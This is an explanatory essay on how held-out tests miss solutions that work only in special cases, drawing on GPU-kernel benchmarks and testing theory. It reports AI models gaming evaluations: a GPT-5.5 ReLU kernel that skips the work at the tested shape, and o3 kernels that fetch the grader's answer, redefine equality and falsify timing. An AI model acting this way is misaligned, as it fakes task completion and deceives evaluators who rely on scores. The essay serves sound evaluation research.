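# Which input dimensions held-out evaluations must vary to catch solutions that work only in special cases

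## Held-out checks and the wrong solutions that pass them

A held-out check tests a program or an AI model on inputs that the solver did not see while producing or training it. Software engineers grade programs with hidden tests, and machine-learning researchers test trained models on data they kept out of training. Both do this to distinguish a solution that performs the task from one that has only stored the answers to the known examples.

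Held-out inputs can differ from the known ones in their contents but match them in everything else, such as length, sign, number format or setting. A solution that works only under those shared conditions then passes the check. This matters more now that language models write so much code, because developers rely on automatic checks both to rank the models and to reward them in training.

SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a reference guide for software engineers, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite domain. A wrong solution can therefore pass if it fails only on inputs that were not selected.

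### The parts of a check

A held-out check of a program that sorts lists of numbers has four parts. The *specification* states which inputs the program must handle and what it must do with them. Here, it must accept any finite list and return the same numbers in ascending order. The *generator* is the procedure that produces test inputs, including the probability of each kind. In this example, it draws ten different whole numbers at random. The *oracle* decides whether an output is right, and is perhaps a trusted older sorting program. The *pass rule* turns the oracle's verdicts into a result, for instance by requiring all of a hundred outputs to be right.

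Of these parts, the oracle has been studied the most. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats an oracle as a fallible aid that can lead a tester into either a miss, which is believing that a faulty program has passed, or a false alarm, which is believing that a sound program has failed. A miss can also happen with a perfect oracle if the generator never produces an input on which the program goes wrong.

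An *axis* is one respect in which inputs can differ. Lists, for example, can differ in length and in whether any number repeats. A *fixed axis* is one that stays the same in every input the check draws. The sorting check above has at least two fixed axes, because its lists always contain ten numbers and never repeat one. An input's *structure* is its form, and its *values* are the contents that fill that form. Swapping one set of ten different numbers for another changes only the values, while adding an eleventh number or using the same number twice changes the structure.

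Suppose someone submits a program that sorts the first ten entries of a list and leaves the rest in place. It passes the check every time. Such a program is a *degenerate solution*, one that is right only on a narrow set of inputs. Cruder examples include programs that return a constant, copy the input, or use a lookup table. A *degenerate input* is one on which a wrong method gives the right answer. An already sorted list is a degenerate input for sorting, because a program that does nothing to it is correct. *Degenerate-case passing* happens when a degenerate solution passes a check because the check uses only inputs that the solution handles correctly.

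A little notation makes the condition exact. Let f be the correct function, g the submitted solution and V the set of valid inputs under the specification. The *disagreement region* of g is

D = {x in V : g(x) ≠ f(x)}.

Let S be the set of inputs the generator can produce. With a faultless oracle, the check can catch g only if S and D overlap. For the ten-entry sorter, D contains only lists longer than ten and S contains only lists of exactly ten, so the check cannot catch it. When S and D do overlap, the chance of catching g depends on how often the generator produces inputs in the overlap. Each wrong solution has its own disagreement region, so fixing an axis may be harmless for one and make another impossible to catch.

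### A ReLU kernel that returns its input

GPU code written by language models provides an unusually clear real example of wrong solutions passing held-out checks. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one numerical operation on a graphics processor (GPU), and faster kernels make neural networks cheaper to run. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks. In each, a model receives a working program in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and must write a faster version with the same behaviour.

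KernelBench has all four parts of a check. The PyTorch program is both the specification and the oracle. The generator fills arrays of one prescribed shape with random numbers. A kernel passes if its output matches the reference on five such inputs, within a tolerance that allows for rounding. Ouyang and colleagues chose five after testing 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values did so on every input. The developers also fixed the shape deliberately. They explain in *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of the benchmark, that a kernel tuned to one shape can be much faster than a general one, and that they wanted cheap specialised kernels.

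One of the tasks is ReLU, which replaces every negative number in an array with zero and leaves the other numbers alone: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined seven language models' submissions to the benchmark, including an answer to this task from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The task's generator draws an array of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, with every entry between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the generator's code, so GPT-5.5 had the array's shape and range of values but not the particular numbers.

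The ReLU solution has two branches. If the input has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, it returns the input unchanged. For any other shape, it calls a kernel that computes ReLU correctly. The check used five inputs, all of the first shape. They held about eight billion numbers, but none was negative, so the unchanged input was always the right answer. Returning an array unchanged takes almost no time, so the solution scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest that Zhang and colleagues saw in the benchmark.

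An evaluator who distrusted this result could change the inputs in several ways, and most of them would not help:

| Test input | Branch that runs | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested shape, new non-negative values | Shortcut | Input unchanged, which is right | Pass |
| New shape, non-negative values | Real kernel | Correct ReLU | Pass |
| New shape, some negative values | Real kernel | Correct ReLU | Pass |
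| Tested shape, some negative values | Shortcut | Negative numbers left in place | Fail |

New positive values do not expose the error, because the sign of the inputs has to change. New shapes hide it, even when the new inputs contain negative numbers, because they run the branch that works. The disagreement region consists of arrays that have the tested shape and at least one negative entry. One such entry is enough to expose the error if it is further from zero than the tolerance, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.001. They caught the kernel by multiplying the original inputs by −1, one of the transformations in their hidden test suite.

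Zhang and colleagues also argue that neither new shapes nor new distributions of values can expose a shortcut that runs only at one shape. The table supports this for shapes, but the claim is too strong for distributions, because their own negated inputs, which exposed the shortcut, are a new distribution at the old shape. In *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added an optional generator that can draw numbers between −1 and 1, which would have exposed the kernel at the tested shape.

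The reported speedup was also a warning sign, and checking it required no new inputs. The same revision recommends comparing every reported time with the hardware's physical limits. A real ReLU on this array must read and write 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, about 13 gigabytes in total. The H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the operation needs at least about 2.7 milliseconds. For a kernel that does all the work to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take about a second, but the Stanford developers timed their ReLU task at roughly seven milliseconds on an H100, an earlier GPU. The comparison exposes this shortcut because it skips all the work, but the speedup from skipping only a tenth would look like ordinary good engineering.

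Zhang and colleagues call the kernel deliberate reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. They point to the exact match between the guard and the test's shape, and the correct ReLU in the other branch supports their view. However, Ouyang and colleagues describe the input functions in each task as specifying the exact tensors (arrays of numbers) that the kernel needs to handle. Read literally, this means the task required only a kernel for non-negative arrays of one size. That reading makes the task trivial, since ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, but it shows that whether a solution counts as wrong depends heavily on the specification.

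A solution that passes only in a special case can arise without intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that improve by simulated evolution, includes a task in which food and poison always alternated. A solution could do well by alternating its responses, without ever telling food from poison. Because the order never varied, blind selection was enough to produce this strategy.

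### Other ways to pass without solving the task

In degenerate-case passing, the solution's output really is correct on every input the check uses. This distinguishes it from other failures, which are easy to confuse with it partly because people call all of them reward hacking.

Some solutions pass a check by obtaining a leaked answer instead of computing it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes a kernel written by OpenAI's o3 that searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already computed, then returned it. Leaks can also be accidental. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR discarded one implausibly fast kernel that had probably received memory still holding the reference solution's output.

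Tampering means changing whatever checks the output. In another of METR's cases, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison with the right answer returned true. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study such behavior, lets a coding agent either read the answers from the file of test cases or edit the testing files.

A timing trick falsifies the solver's measured speed. The o3 kernel that searched for the answer also disabled the step that makes the grader's clock wait for the GPU to finish.

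The two problems therefore need different remedies. Varying the inputs doesn't stop a leak, because the grader computes a fresh answer for each new input and the leak exposes that answer too. Isolating the grader can stop the leak, but it doesn't catch the ReLU kernel, which would still return the right array in almost no time if it were given the same non-negative array on another machine with no grader present.

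*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of the rewards used for coding agents, distinguishes tampering from code that memorises visible tests by branching on sample inputs or expected strings. Such code is more similar to the ReLU kernel than tampering is, but an ordinary held-out check with fresh values usually catches it. The ReLU kernel passes that check because it relies on a property that the visible and fresh values share.

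In the reverse situation, a weak oracle accepts wrong outputs. In a well-known example from the 2018 collection, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs code by evolution, and scored each repair by whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. An oracle that also compared the output's contents with the input's would have caught the fault on the first non-empty input list, but testing more varied lists would not have helped.

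Some suspicious passes turn out to be correct. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose reference program outputs zero for every input. One of them takes the largest number in each row, subtracts the mean of that single number (which is the number itself), and applies a function that maps zero to zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three and scored speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. The disagreement region is empty, so no input could make the answer fail. The tasks themselves were flawed, and Zhang and colleagues dropped all three.

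METR had earlier used filters for related faults to remove 45 of the 250 tasks. Two of its examples show that a kernel with constant output can be correct or can be wrong and still pass. The mean of a softmax, an operation that turns a set of numbers into shares adding up to one, is the same for every input of a given size, so a constant is a correct solution. The other example is relu(x − 2). If the generator only draws numbers below 2, the result is always zero and a kernel that returns zeros will pass, but that kernel fails on any number above 2. The test inputs can't distinguish the two cases, so a check needs inputs from outside the generator's range or some algebra.

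An evaluator who can read the ReLU code can easily choose the right test, which keeps the input's shape and changes its sign. Normally, though, an evaluator has to choose the test generator before seeing any submission, for a task whose inputs differ in dozens of ways. The ReLU case shows that varying the wrong dimension can make a test miss the fault, so the evaluator needs a way to tell which ones a held-out check must vary.

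## Why more random samples do not help when an axis is fixed

An obvious way to strengthen a held-out check is to draw more inputs. Whether this helps depends on q, the chance that a single draw falls in the submitted solution's disagreement region. If the draws are independent and one wrong output is enough to fail, a wrong solution survives n draws with probability

(1 − q)^n.

If a solution fails on a fraction q of random draws, it survives n independent draws with probability (1 − q)^n. For any q above zero, this probability shrinks towards zero as n grows. A 95% chance of catching the solution takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) draws, which is close to 3/q when q is small. For example, catching a solution that fails on one draw in a hundred takes 299 draws. But if q is zero, the survival probability stays at 1 for any number of draws.

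### Splitting the chance by structure

Grouping the inputs by structure makes it easier to see how q can be zero. Let P(s) be the probability that the generator produces structure s, and let q(s) be the chance that an input with that structure, filled with the generator's values, is in the disagreement region. Then

q = Σ P(s) · q(s),

where the sum runs over every structure that the specification allows. A structure is *revealing* if its q(s) is above zero. When the generator gives every revealing structure a probability of zero, every term in the sum is zero and the solution is certain to survive. Drawing more inputs leaves each P(s) as it was.

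Take a program that should handle lists of 1 to 1,024 numbers. It is right on all of them except lists with a single entry, where it always fails, perhaps because it looks for a second entry. The number of draws an evaluator needs depends on how often the generator produces length 1:

| Generator | q | Draws for a 95% chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Length always 256 | 0 | No number is enough |
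| Length uniform from 1 to 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |
| Length 1 in one draw out of twenty | 1/20 | 59 |
| Length 1 on purpose | 1 | 1 |

If lengths are drawn uniformly at random, five draws would find this fault about 0.5% of the time and a hundred draws about 9% of the time. A single test deliberately set at the boundary value is enough to find it.

Random values can still matter when the tests use an input structure that can expose the fault. Suppose the program failed on single-entry lists only when the entry was negative, and half of the generator's numbers were negative. Five tests at length 1 would then find the fault 97% of the time, whereas tests with uniformly drawn lengths would need 6,134 draws for a 95% chance.

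A generator may also be able to produce every valid input yet rarely trigger a particular fault. In lecture slides on why random testing isn't enough, Easterbrook (2001) uses a function that checks whether two whole numbers are equal. A degenerate version that always returns false is wrong only on equal pairs. If the generator draws two 32-bit integers independently, equal pairs turn up about once in 4.3 billion draws, so a 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 12.9 billion draws, whereas a tester who thinks to try two equal numbers needs only one test.

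The split also helps interpret the experiment behind KernelBench's choice of five test inputs. Its results were all or nothing, so q at the one tested shape was close to either 0 or 1. This is good evidence that five draws are enough for the values the generator produces at that shape, but not evidence about other shapes, which the experiment didn't test.

The same calculation applies to any axis, including a property of the values such as sign. In the ReLU task, arrays with a negative entry had probability zero, so the check could not have caught GPT-5.5's shortcut however many arrays it drew.

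### When random values do suffice

For some tasks, a few random values are mathematically guaranteed to expose any error of a given kind. The best-known guarantee concerns polynomials, which are expressions built from variables by addition, subtraction and multiplication. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats.

Assume that the correct function and a submitted one are different polynomials of degree at most d. If a test draws each input variable independently and uniformly from a finite set R of numbers, the two functions give the same output with probability at most d/|R|, where |R| is the number of elements in R. This follows from applying the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*, which bounds the probability that a polynomial that is not identically zero evaluates to zero at a random input, to the difference between the two functions.

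Suppose a program should compute the area of a rectangle as width × height but computes width × width instead. The difference between the two formulas is a polynomial of degree 2. If the generator draws both sides independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, each test has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of missing the error, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The actual chance is 1 in 1,000, because the formulas agree only when the sides are equal. If the generator draws only squares, the program passes every test, no matter how many are run. The lemma does not apply in that case because the sides are not independent.

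The lemma also requires the submitted program to compute a low-degree polynomial. The bound doesn't hold for a program that has a branch for one special input and agrees with the correct polynomial everywhere else.

*Freivalds' check* avoids that restriction by testing an output directly. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two m-by-m matrices, A and B. The check draws a vector r of m entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3m² multiplications, while schoolbook matrix multiplication takes m³. The two results always match if C is right and match at most half the time if it is wrong.

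Let E = AB − C. If C is wrong, E has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Er is zero, which requires row i of Er to be zero. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes row i of Er by that nonzero entry, so at most one of the two values can give zero. Twenty independent vectors therefore leave a chance of less than one in a million that a wrong C passes, regardless of the error or the program that made it.

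Both guarantees apply only to the size tested. For example, a program that multiplies m-by-m matrices in two-by-two blocks and ignores any leftover row and column is wrong whenever m is odd. At m = 256, every product it returns is right, so Freivalds' check accepts them all. A test based on the lemma would also find no error at that size, because the program computes exactly the right polynomials in the 131,072 entries of the two input matrices. At m = 257, the task involves different polynomials in 132,098 entries, and the lemma does not relate them to the polynomials at m = 256.

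Varying the size can still leave its parity fixed. Many GPU programmers like powers of two, but testing all ten from 2 to 1,024 would never include an odd size. If sizes were drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,024, half would be odd, and a program that fails on every odd size would pass five random tests only about 3% of the time.

### Reliable and valid tests

In the 1970s, researchers in software testing asked when a successful test proves a program correct. Goodenough and Gerhart gave an answer in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), where they proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem concerns the *criterion* by which a tester chooses test sets. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates the two properties that such a criterion needs:

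- It is *reliable* for a program if every test set that meets it gives the same verdict.
- It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that meets it is enough to show that a program is correct. Suppose a program passed but had an error. Validity means it would fail some test set that meets the criterion, and reliability means it would then fail all of them, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

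The program that fails only on lists of length 1 shows the difference between reliability and validity. The criterion "100 random lists of length 256" is reliable because the program passes every such test set, but it is not valid because none of them can expose the fault. The criterion "100 random lists of any length from 1 to 1,024" is valid because some of its test sets include a list of length 1. It is not reliable because, if lengths are drawn uniformly, about nine in ten test sets contain no such list. Drawing more lists helps with that inconsistency, but it cannot make the fixed-length criterion valid.

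Zhu, Hall and May note in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that, for any given program, a test criterion is always reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no permitted test set exposes, so every permitted set passes, and this consistent result makes the criterion reliable. Repeated passes on fresh draws are therefore weak evidence that a solution is correct, since a check that cannot detect the fault gives the same result.

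As Zhu and colleagues also report, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion can satisfy both requirements in general. Goodenough and Gerhart had already said that the theorem's usefulness depends on showing that a test is reliable. They also gave examples of why running every statement or path in a program is usually not enough. The ReLU kernel is a modern example, since two test arrays can run both of its branches without exposing its flaw.

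In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), Weyuker and Ostrand extended the theory by dividing the inputs into groups. As Bougé explains it, each group should be uniform, so that if a program is right on one member, it is right on all of them. One test per group would then be enough. Grouping lists by length works for the length-1 fault, because q(s) is either 0 or 1 for every length, but grouping arrays by shape fails for the ReLU kernel, because only some arrays of the tested shape expose the error. Bougé calls the claim that a group is uniform a *hypothesis* about the program. An evaluator has to assume it before testing, because no finite number of passes can establish it.

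### Adequacy against a class of rivals

Another approach treats testing as the reverse of learning. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015) describe Weyuker's 1983 proposal to infer a model of a system from its outputs on the test set, and to count the test set as adequate if the model is accurate. Bergadano and Gunetti's formal version, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, requires the inferred program to be equivalent to both the program under test and its specification.

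By this standard, ten-entry lists are a poor test of sorting, no matter how many are used. "Sort the list" and "sort the first ten entries" both fit every example, so which one a learner infers depends on its bias toward one kind of program. Bergadano and Gunetti argue that induction in general requires first settling the class of programs that the learner could produce.

*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* discusses a statistical way to relax the standard by allowing the inferred model to be inaccurate within some tolerance. Similarly, the survival formula implies that if a solution passes 3,000 independent draws, an evaluator can be 95% confident that q is below about 0.1%. But q depends on the generator. If the generator produces only lists of length 256, a solution can have a q of zero and still be wrong on every other length.

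Budd and Angluin, whose work Bergadano and Gunetti build on, distinguished two notions of correctness. The first compares a program with a known correct version, and the second compares it with a set of alternative programs that should include at least one correct solution. Under the second notion, a test set is adequate for the program if, for every alternative that is not equivalent to it, the set contains an input on which their outputs differ.

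For a held-out check with a trusted oracle, the comparison runs between the correct function and the wrong solutions that someone might submit. Let W be a class of such solutions, and let D(g) be the disagreement region of a solution g. A test set T is adequate against W if

T contains at least one input from D(g) for every g in W.

Whether a test set is adequate depends on W. A hundred random lists of length 256 may be adequate if W contains only programs that return zeros or copy the input, but not if it also includes a program that sorts only the first 256 entries. If W includes every possible program, no test set that omits a valid input is adequate, because W then contains a lookup table that gives the right answer for every test and a wrong answer for some omitted input.

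The number of wrong solutions matters much less than whether the generator can produce inputs on which they fail. Suppose W contains 1,000 wrong solutions, each with a q of at least 1%. The chance that any of them survives n draws is at most 1,000 × 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 986 draws. For a single such solution, 299 draws are enough, so a thousand times as many wrong solutions require little more than three times as many draws. But if W also contains one solution with a q of zero, that solution always survives, so no number of draws can bring the chance below 5%.

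Restricting W can make a very small test set adequate. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues studied LISP programs that only take lists apart and put them together, with no branches or loops. They proved that one input whose elements are all different is enough to distinguish a well-formed program of this kind from every other. They also proved that if an automatic method can produce a test set that separates a program from every inequivalent rival in a class, then running the program and any of those rivals on that test set decides whether the two are equivalent. No algorithm can decide equivalence for most interesting programming languages, so the class has to be narrower than the language.

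Budd and colleagues also give a small example of a test set that is adequate against one class of programs but fails against a slightly larger one. The example uses decision tables, which are programs that choose actions from the answers to yes-or-no conditions. The tables have four conditions, so there are sixteen possible inputs. The original table's action depends on whether conditions 1 and 3 match, and a rival's depends on whether conditions 2 and 4 match. Eight test inputs rule out every version of the original table in which a single "don't care" entry has become a yes or a no, but the rival passes all eight.

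Each condition is "yes" in four of those tests and "no" in the other four, so a tester checking the conditions one by one would see no fixed axis. But in all eight tests, conditions 1 and 3 match if and only if conditions 2 and 4 match. The two tables disagree on the input "no, no, yes, no", which breaks this pattern, so repeated sampling from the eight inputs would never produce it.

Bergadano and Gunetti give a procedure for building an adequate test set. Given a program and a finite class of alternatives, they look for an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far. They then search for an input on which the two differ and add it to the test set, or drop the alternative if the two programs are equivalent. The procedure ends when no such alternatives remain. The resulting test set is adequate if equivalence is decidable for the class.

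Suppose the procedure is applied to sorting, with a class that contains a correct program and two incorrect ones. The first incorrect program returns its input unchanged, and the list (2, 1) rules it out. The second sorts only the first ten entries, so it gets (2, 1) right, and the procedure must find a list with more than ten entries to rule it out. If the class had not included the second program, the procedure would have stopped at (2, 1), and the test set would have been adequate by definition even though it never varied the length.

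### When the class is incomplete

Nobody can list every way a solution might be wrong. Budd and colleagues narrow the possibilities with the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which assumes that a competent programmer's code is either correct or close to a correct program. Testers can then generate rival programs by making small, deliberate changes to the code. But the formal analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for the Investigation of Testing* (1983) found that this hypothesis is not enough to give the method the high reliability that others had claimed for it.

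The hypothesis is an even worse fit for solutions produced by optimising a score, because it describes someone who is trying to write the right program and makes a small mistake. GPT-5.5's ReLU submission contained the right program, but also a branch that skipped it during the test.

Still, leaving W unstated doesn't remove the problem. Bergadano and Gunetti argue that every method of generating tests without a specification relies on a set of alternatives, sometimes implicitly. An evaluator who tests only length 256 and treats a pass as proof of correctness assumes that no submission is right at that length and wrong at another. If the evaluator states this assumption, others can at least challenge it.

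The evaluator also does not have to name each rival. "Every program that fails on all lists of length 1" describes infinitely many wrong solutions, and one test at length 1 catches any of them. For programs that fail on at least a tenth of such lists, 29 random tests at length 1 give a 95% chance of catching any particular one. Bergadano and Gunetti also reject a single general-purpose class of rivals because, they argue, each problem and each implementation has its own weaknesses and likely errors. The class should therefore grow as evaluators discover new shortcuts.

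This reply is weakest when the solver knows the generator. The solver can then look for a solution that fails only on inputs the generator never produces, and fresh random values will not catch it. But the evaluator can read the generator too, and can add a rival for each axis the generator fixes. In the ReLU task, the rivals would be one kernel that works only at the tested shape and another that works only on non-negative numbers. A new shape would catch the first, and negative numbers at the original shape would catch the second. The test with negative numbers would also have caught GPT-5.5's kernel, even if the evaluator had not thought to combine the two conditions.

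## Sizes, shapes and number formats: evidence from GPU kernels

KernelBench fixes the shape of each task's inputs, and shape matters more for a kernel than for most programs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so a kernel divides its input into blocks of a fixed size and processes many blocks in parallel. In an introductory example for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, a vector of 256 numbers divides evenly into four blocks of 64.

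A vector of 250 numbers also takes four blocks, but the last one holds only 58 numbers, and its other six positions lie beyond the end of the vector. This partly filled block is the *tail*. To avoid reading or writing memory outside the vector, the kernel uses a *mask* that records which of the block's positions fall inside the vector.

Masking the reads and writes is enough for an operation that treats each number separately, such as ReLU. An operation that combines numbers also needs the right fill value for the masked positions. Zero works for a sum, but a maximum needs minus infinity, because zero would exceed every value in a row of negative numbers. A kernel with the wrong fill value can fail only when a block has masked positions, so with blocks of 64, tests on vectors of length 256 cannot expose the error, because 256 is a multiple of 64.

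### A softmax kernel that pads with zeros

Softmax turns a row of n numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Z, where Z = exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ).

The kernel in Triton's *Fused Softmax*, an official tutorial, handles each row of a matrix in five steps:

1. It takes the smallest power of two that is at least n as the block size, because Triton requires power-of-two blocks.
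2. It loads the n numbers and fills the remaining positions with minus infinity.
3. It subtracts the largest number from every position, which prevents overflow and leaves the result unchanged.
4. It exponentiates every position, adds up the results and divides each one by the total.
5. It writes back only the n real positions.

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the padding adds nothing to the total. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a fault in a similar kernel by filling the tail with 0 instead. The exponential of 0 is 1, so each padded position now adds a spurious term. For the row (1, 2, 3), the block has four positions and one of them is padding:

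| Fill value | Exponentials after subtracting 3 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0.135, 0.368, 1, 0 | 1.503 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| Zero | 0.135, 0.368, 1, 0.050 | 1.553 | 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 |

The faulty outputs add up to 0.968 instead of 1. In general, if a row has k padded positions, the faulty kernel multiplies every correct output by

Z / (Z + k).

A row of four numbers fills its block, so k is zero and the output is correct whatever the numbers are. The same is true for rows of 256, 512 or any other power of two.

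The input values also affect how visible the fault is. For (−1, −2, −3), Z is only 0.553, and the outputs are about a third of their correct size. For (10, 9, 8), Z is about 33,000, so the outputs are off by only 0.003%, which is within most tolerances. A check therefore needs both a partly filled block and numbers that are not too large. The Triton tutorial tests its kernel on a matrix of 1,823 rows and 781 columns, an irregular shape that its developers chose to check the padding.

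### Seven ways of choosing test inputs

Sarkar's first study used 24 kernels, 15 correct and 9 with planted faults, and then added one of each. The faults imitate errors that others have documented in model-written kernels, so the results show which faults a check can catch but not how often models make them. The check ran each kernel on a mix of ordinary and boundary sizes (for example, one dimension could be 1, 3, 7, 256 or 1,025) and compared its output with that of a high-precision program. It flagged all ten faulty kernels and passed all sixteen correct ones, with the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

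Sarkar also lists the nine original faulty kernels as passing a benchmark-style check at one fixed shape. This is plausible for the softmax faults but hard to believe for some others. One kernel omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. That error is far outside KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 and would appear at any shape.

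In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) then compared seven strategies on the 26 kernels. For each strategy, every kernel ran on eight inputs, which made 80 tests of faulty kernels and 128 of correct ones. Recall is the share of the 80 tests that failed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 128 that failed. Two of the strategies insert infinities and *NaN* ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as 0/0.

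| Strategy | Inputs | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes | Sizes of 128, 256 or 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Default | Ordinary and boundary sizes mixed | 71% | 0% |
| 32-bit only | Default sizes, one number format | 74% | 0% |
| 16-bit only | Default sizes, one number format | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary sizes | Sizes of 1, 3 or 7 | 78% | 0% |
| NaN injected | 5% of entries become NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
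| Adversarial | Tiny, huge, zero and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |

On average, regular sizes are only a little worse than boundary sizes at exposing faults, because half of the planted faults, such as GELU's missing factor, show up at any size. But regular sizes never exposed either of the two softmax kernels with faulty tails, while boundary sizes exposed one in every test and the other in 62% of tests.

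The second kernel probably passed three of its eight tests because they used rows of length 1. A row of length 1 fills a block of size 1, so there is no padding and the kernel gives the correct result. Rows of length 3 and 7 leave padding, which exposes the error. If the three lengths are equally likely, about two-thirds of the tests should fail, which is close to the five out of eight that did.

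The adversarial strategy's 99% recall is much less impressive than it looks, because correct kernels were also rejected in 94% of tests. The strategy draws each entry from five equally likely groups, one of which consists of NaN and infinities, so an array of only 20 entries has a 99% chance of containing at least one of these values. A correct kernel usually passes NaN through to its output, as the reference program does, but Sarkar's oracle counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returned NaN.

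The same rule also inflates recall, because a faulty kernel that receives NaN and returns NaN counts as caught even if the planted fault had no effect. Sarkar acknowledges that the data cannot separate these cases from real detections. Since the strategy failed correct kernels almost as often as faulty ones, its lead over boundary sizes is weak evidence that extreme values find more faults. Testing with an oracle that accepts NaN wherever the reference returns it would show whether they do.

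### Sizes that hide faults

Boundary sizes did worse than the default strategy on one planted fault, which affects *attention*, a core operation in most language models. Attention takes the dot product of a query vector with each of several key vectors, all containing D numbers. It divides these scores by √D, applies softmax to turn them into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values attached to the keys. The fault omits the division by √D. The default strategy exposed it in 50% of tests and boundary sizes in 25%.

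With eight tests per strategy, that is four failures against two, which could easily be chance, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion. At D = 1, dividing by √D changes nothing, so the faulty kernel produces correct output. Sarkar's first study records that the fault shows when D is at least 8. A single key hides the fault at any D, because softmax gives a lone score a weight of 1 whatever its value.

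Another planted fault is in matrix multiplication, where each output entry is a sum of K products. The faulty kernel overwrites the running total with each new product instead of adding to it, which does no harm at K = 1 because there is only one product. Sarkar's second paper gives K = 1 as an example of a size that exposes this fault, but the first records the kernel as failing when K is greater than 1, as the arithmetic implies.

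Small inputs are often degenerate. For example, the softmax of a single number is always 1, so a kernel that returns ones is correct there. Even if faults cluster at boundaries, testing only the smallest sizes would miss faults that need several terms in a sum or several keys to compare. Sarkar recommends boundary sizes as the standard pass-or-fail check. Combining them with ordinary sizes is safer, because tests can miss the attention and softmax faults at different sizes.

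Tests can also miss a fault when two sizes are equal. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) made thousands of small, deliberate changes to correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. One of their rules changes how a matrix-multiplication kernel finds the start of a row. If a matrix has K columns and is stored row by row, row i starts at position i × K, counting from zero. The altered kernel uses i × N, where N is the number of columns in the other matrix. The two positions are the same whenever K = N, so tests on square matrices of any size miss the error. Multiplying a 5-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-7 matrix exposes it.

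Du and colleagues ran KernelBench's own check on 7,384 altered kernels, each known to fail on at least one valid input. The check missed 16.9% of them overall, including 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and 22.9% of boundary faults, such as a deleted mask or a skipped last row. They attribute the higher rate for boundary faults to the official shapes, which divide evenly into blocks, so the code that handles a partial last block never runs. They also point out that the hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified rescale the input values without varying the shape, so adding more scalings could never expose these faults.

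Very large inputs can hide faults too. In one KernelBench task, each row that goes through softmax has 393,216 entries. The outputs in a row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, while the check accepts any error below 0.01. Du and colleagues note that a kernel returning only zeros therefore passes. Drawing new input values between 0 and 1 does not expose the fault, because with rows this long the outputs are still far smaller than the error the check allows.

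This has also happened with model-written kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a softmax kernel whose rows each add up to 384 instead of 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, or 384 blocks of 1,024, so the kernel appears to have normalised each block separately. Its outputs are hundreds of times too large, but they are only around 0.001, so the error is still within a tolerance of 0.01.

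Shortening the rows might not catch the bug. At length 1,024 there is only one block, so the kernel is correct. At length 2,048, with entries between 0 and 1, the outputs are twice what they should be, but the error stays below 0.001. A row of 2,048 with one entry of 20 in each half would expose the bug, because the outputs for those two entries should be about 0.5 each but would be about 1. The evaluator has to vary the size and the values together, or test directly that each row of outputs adds up to one.

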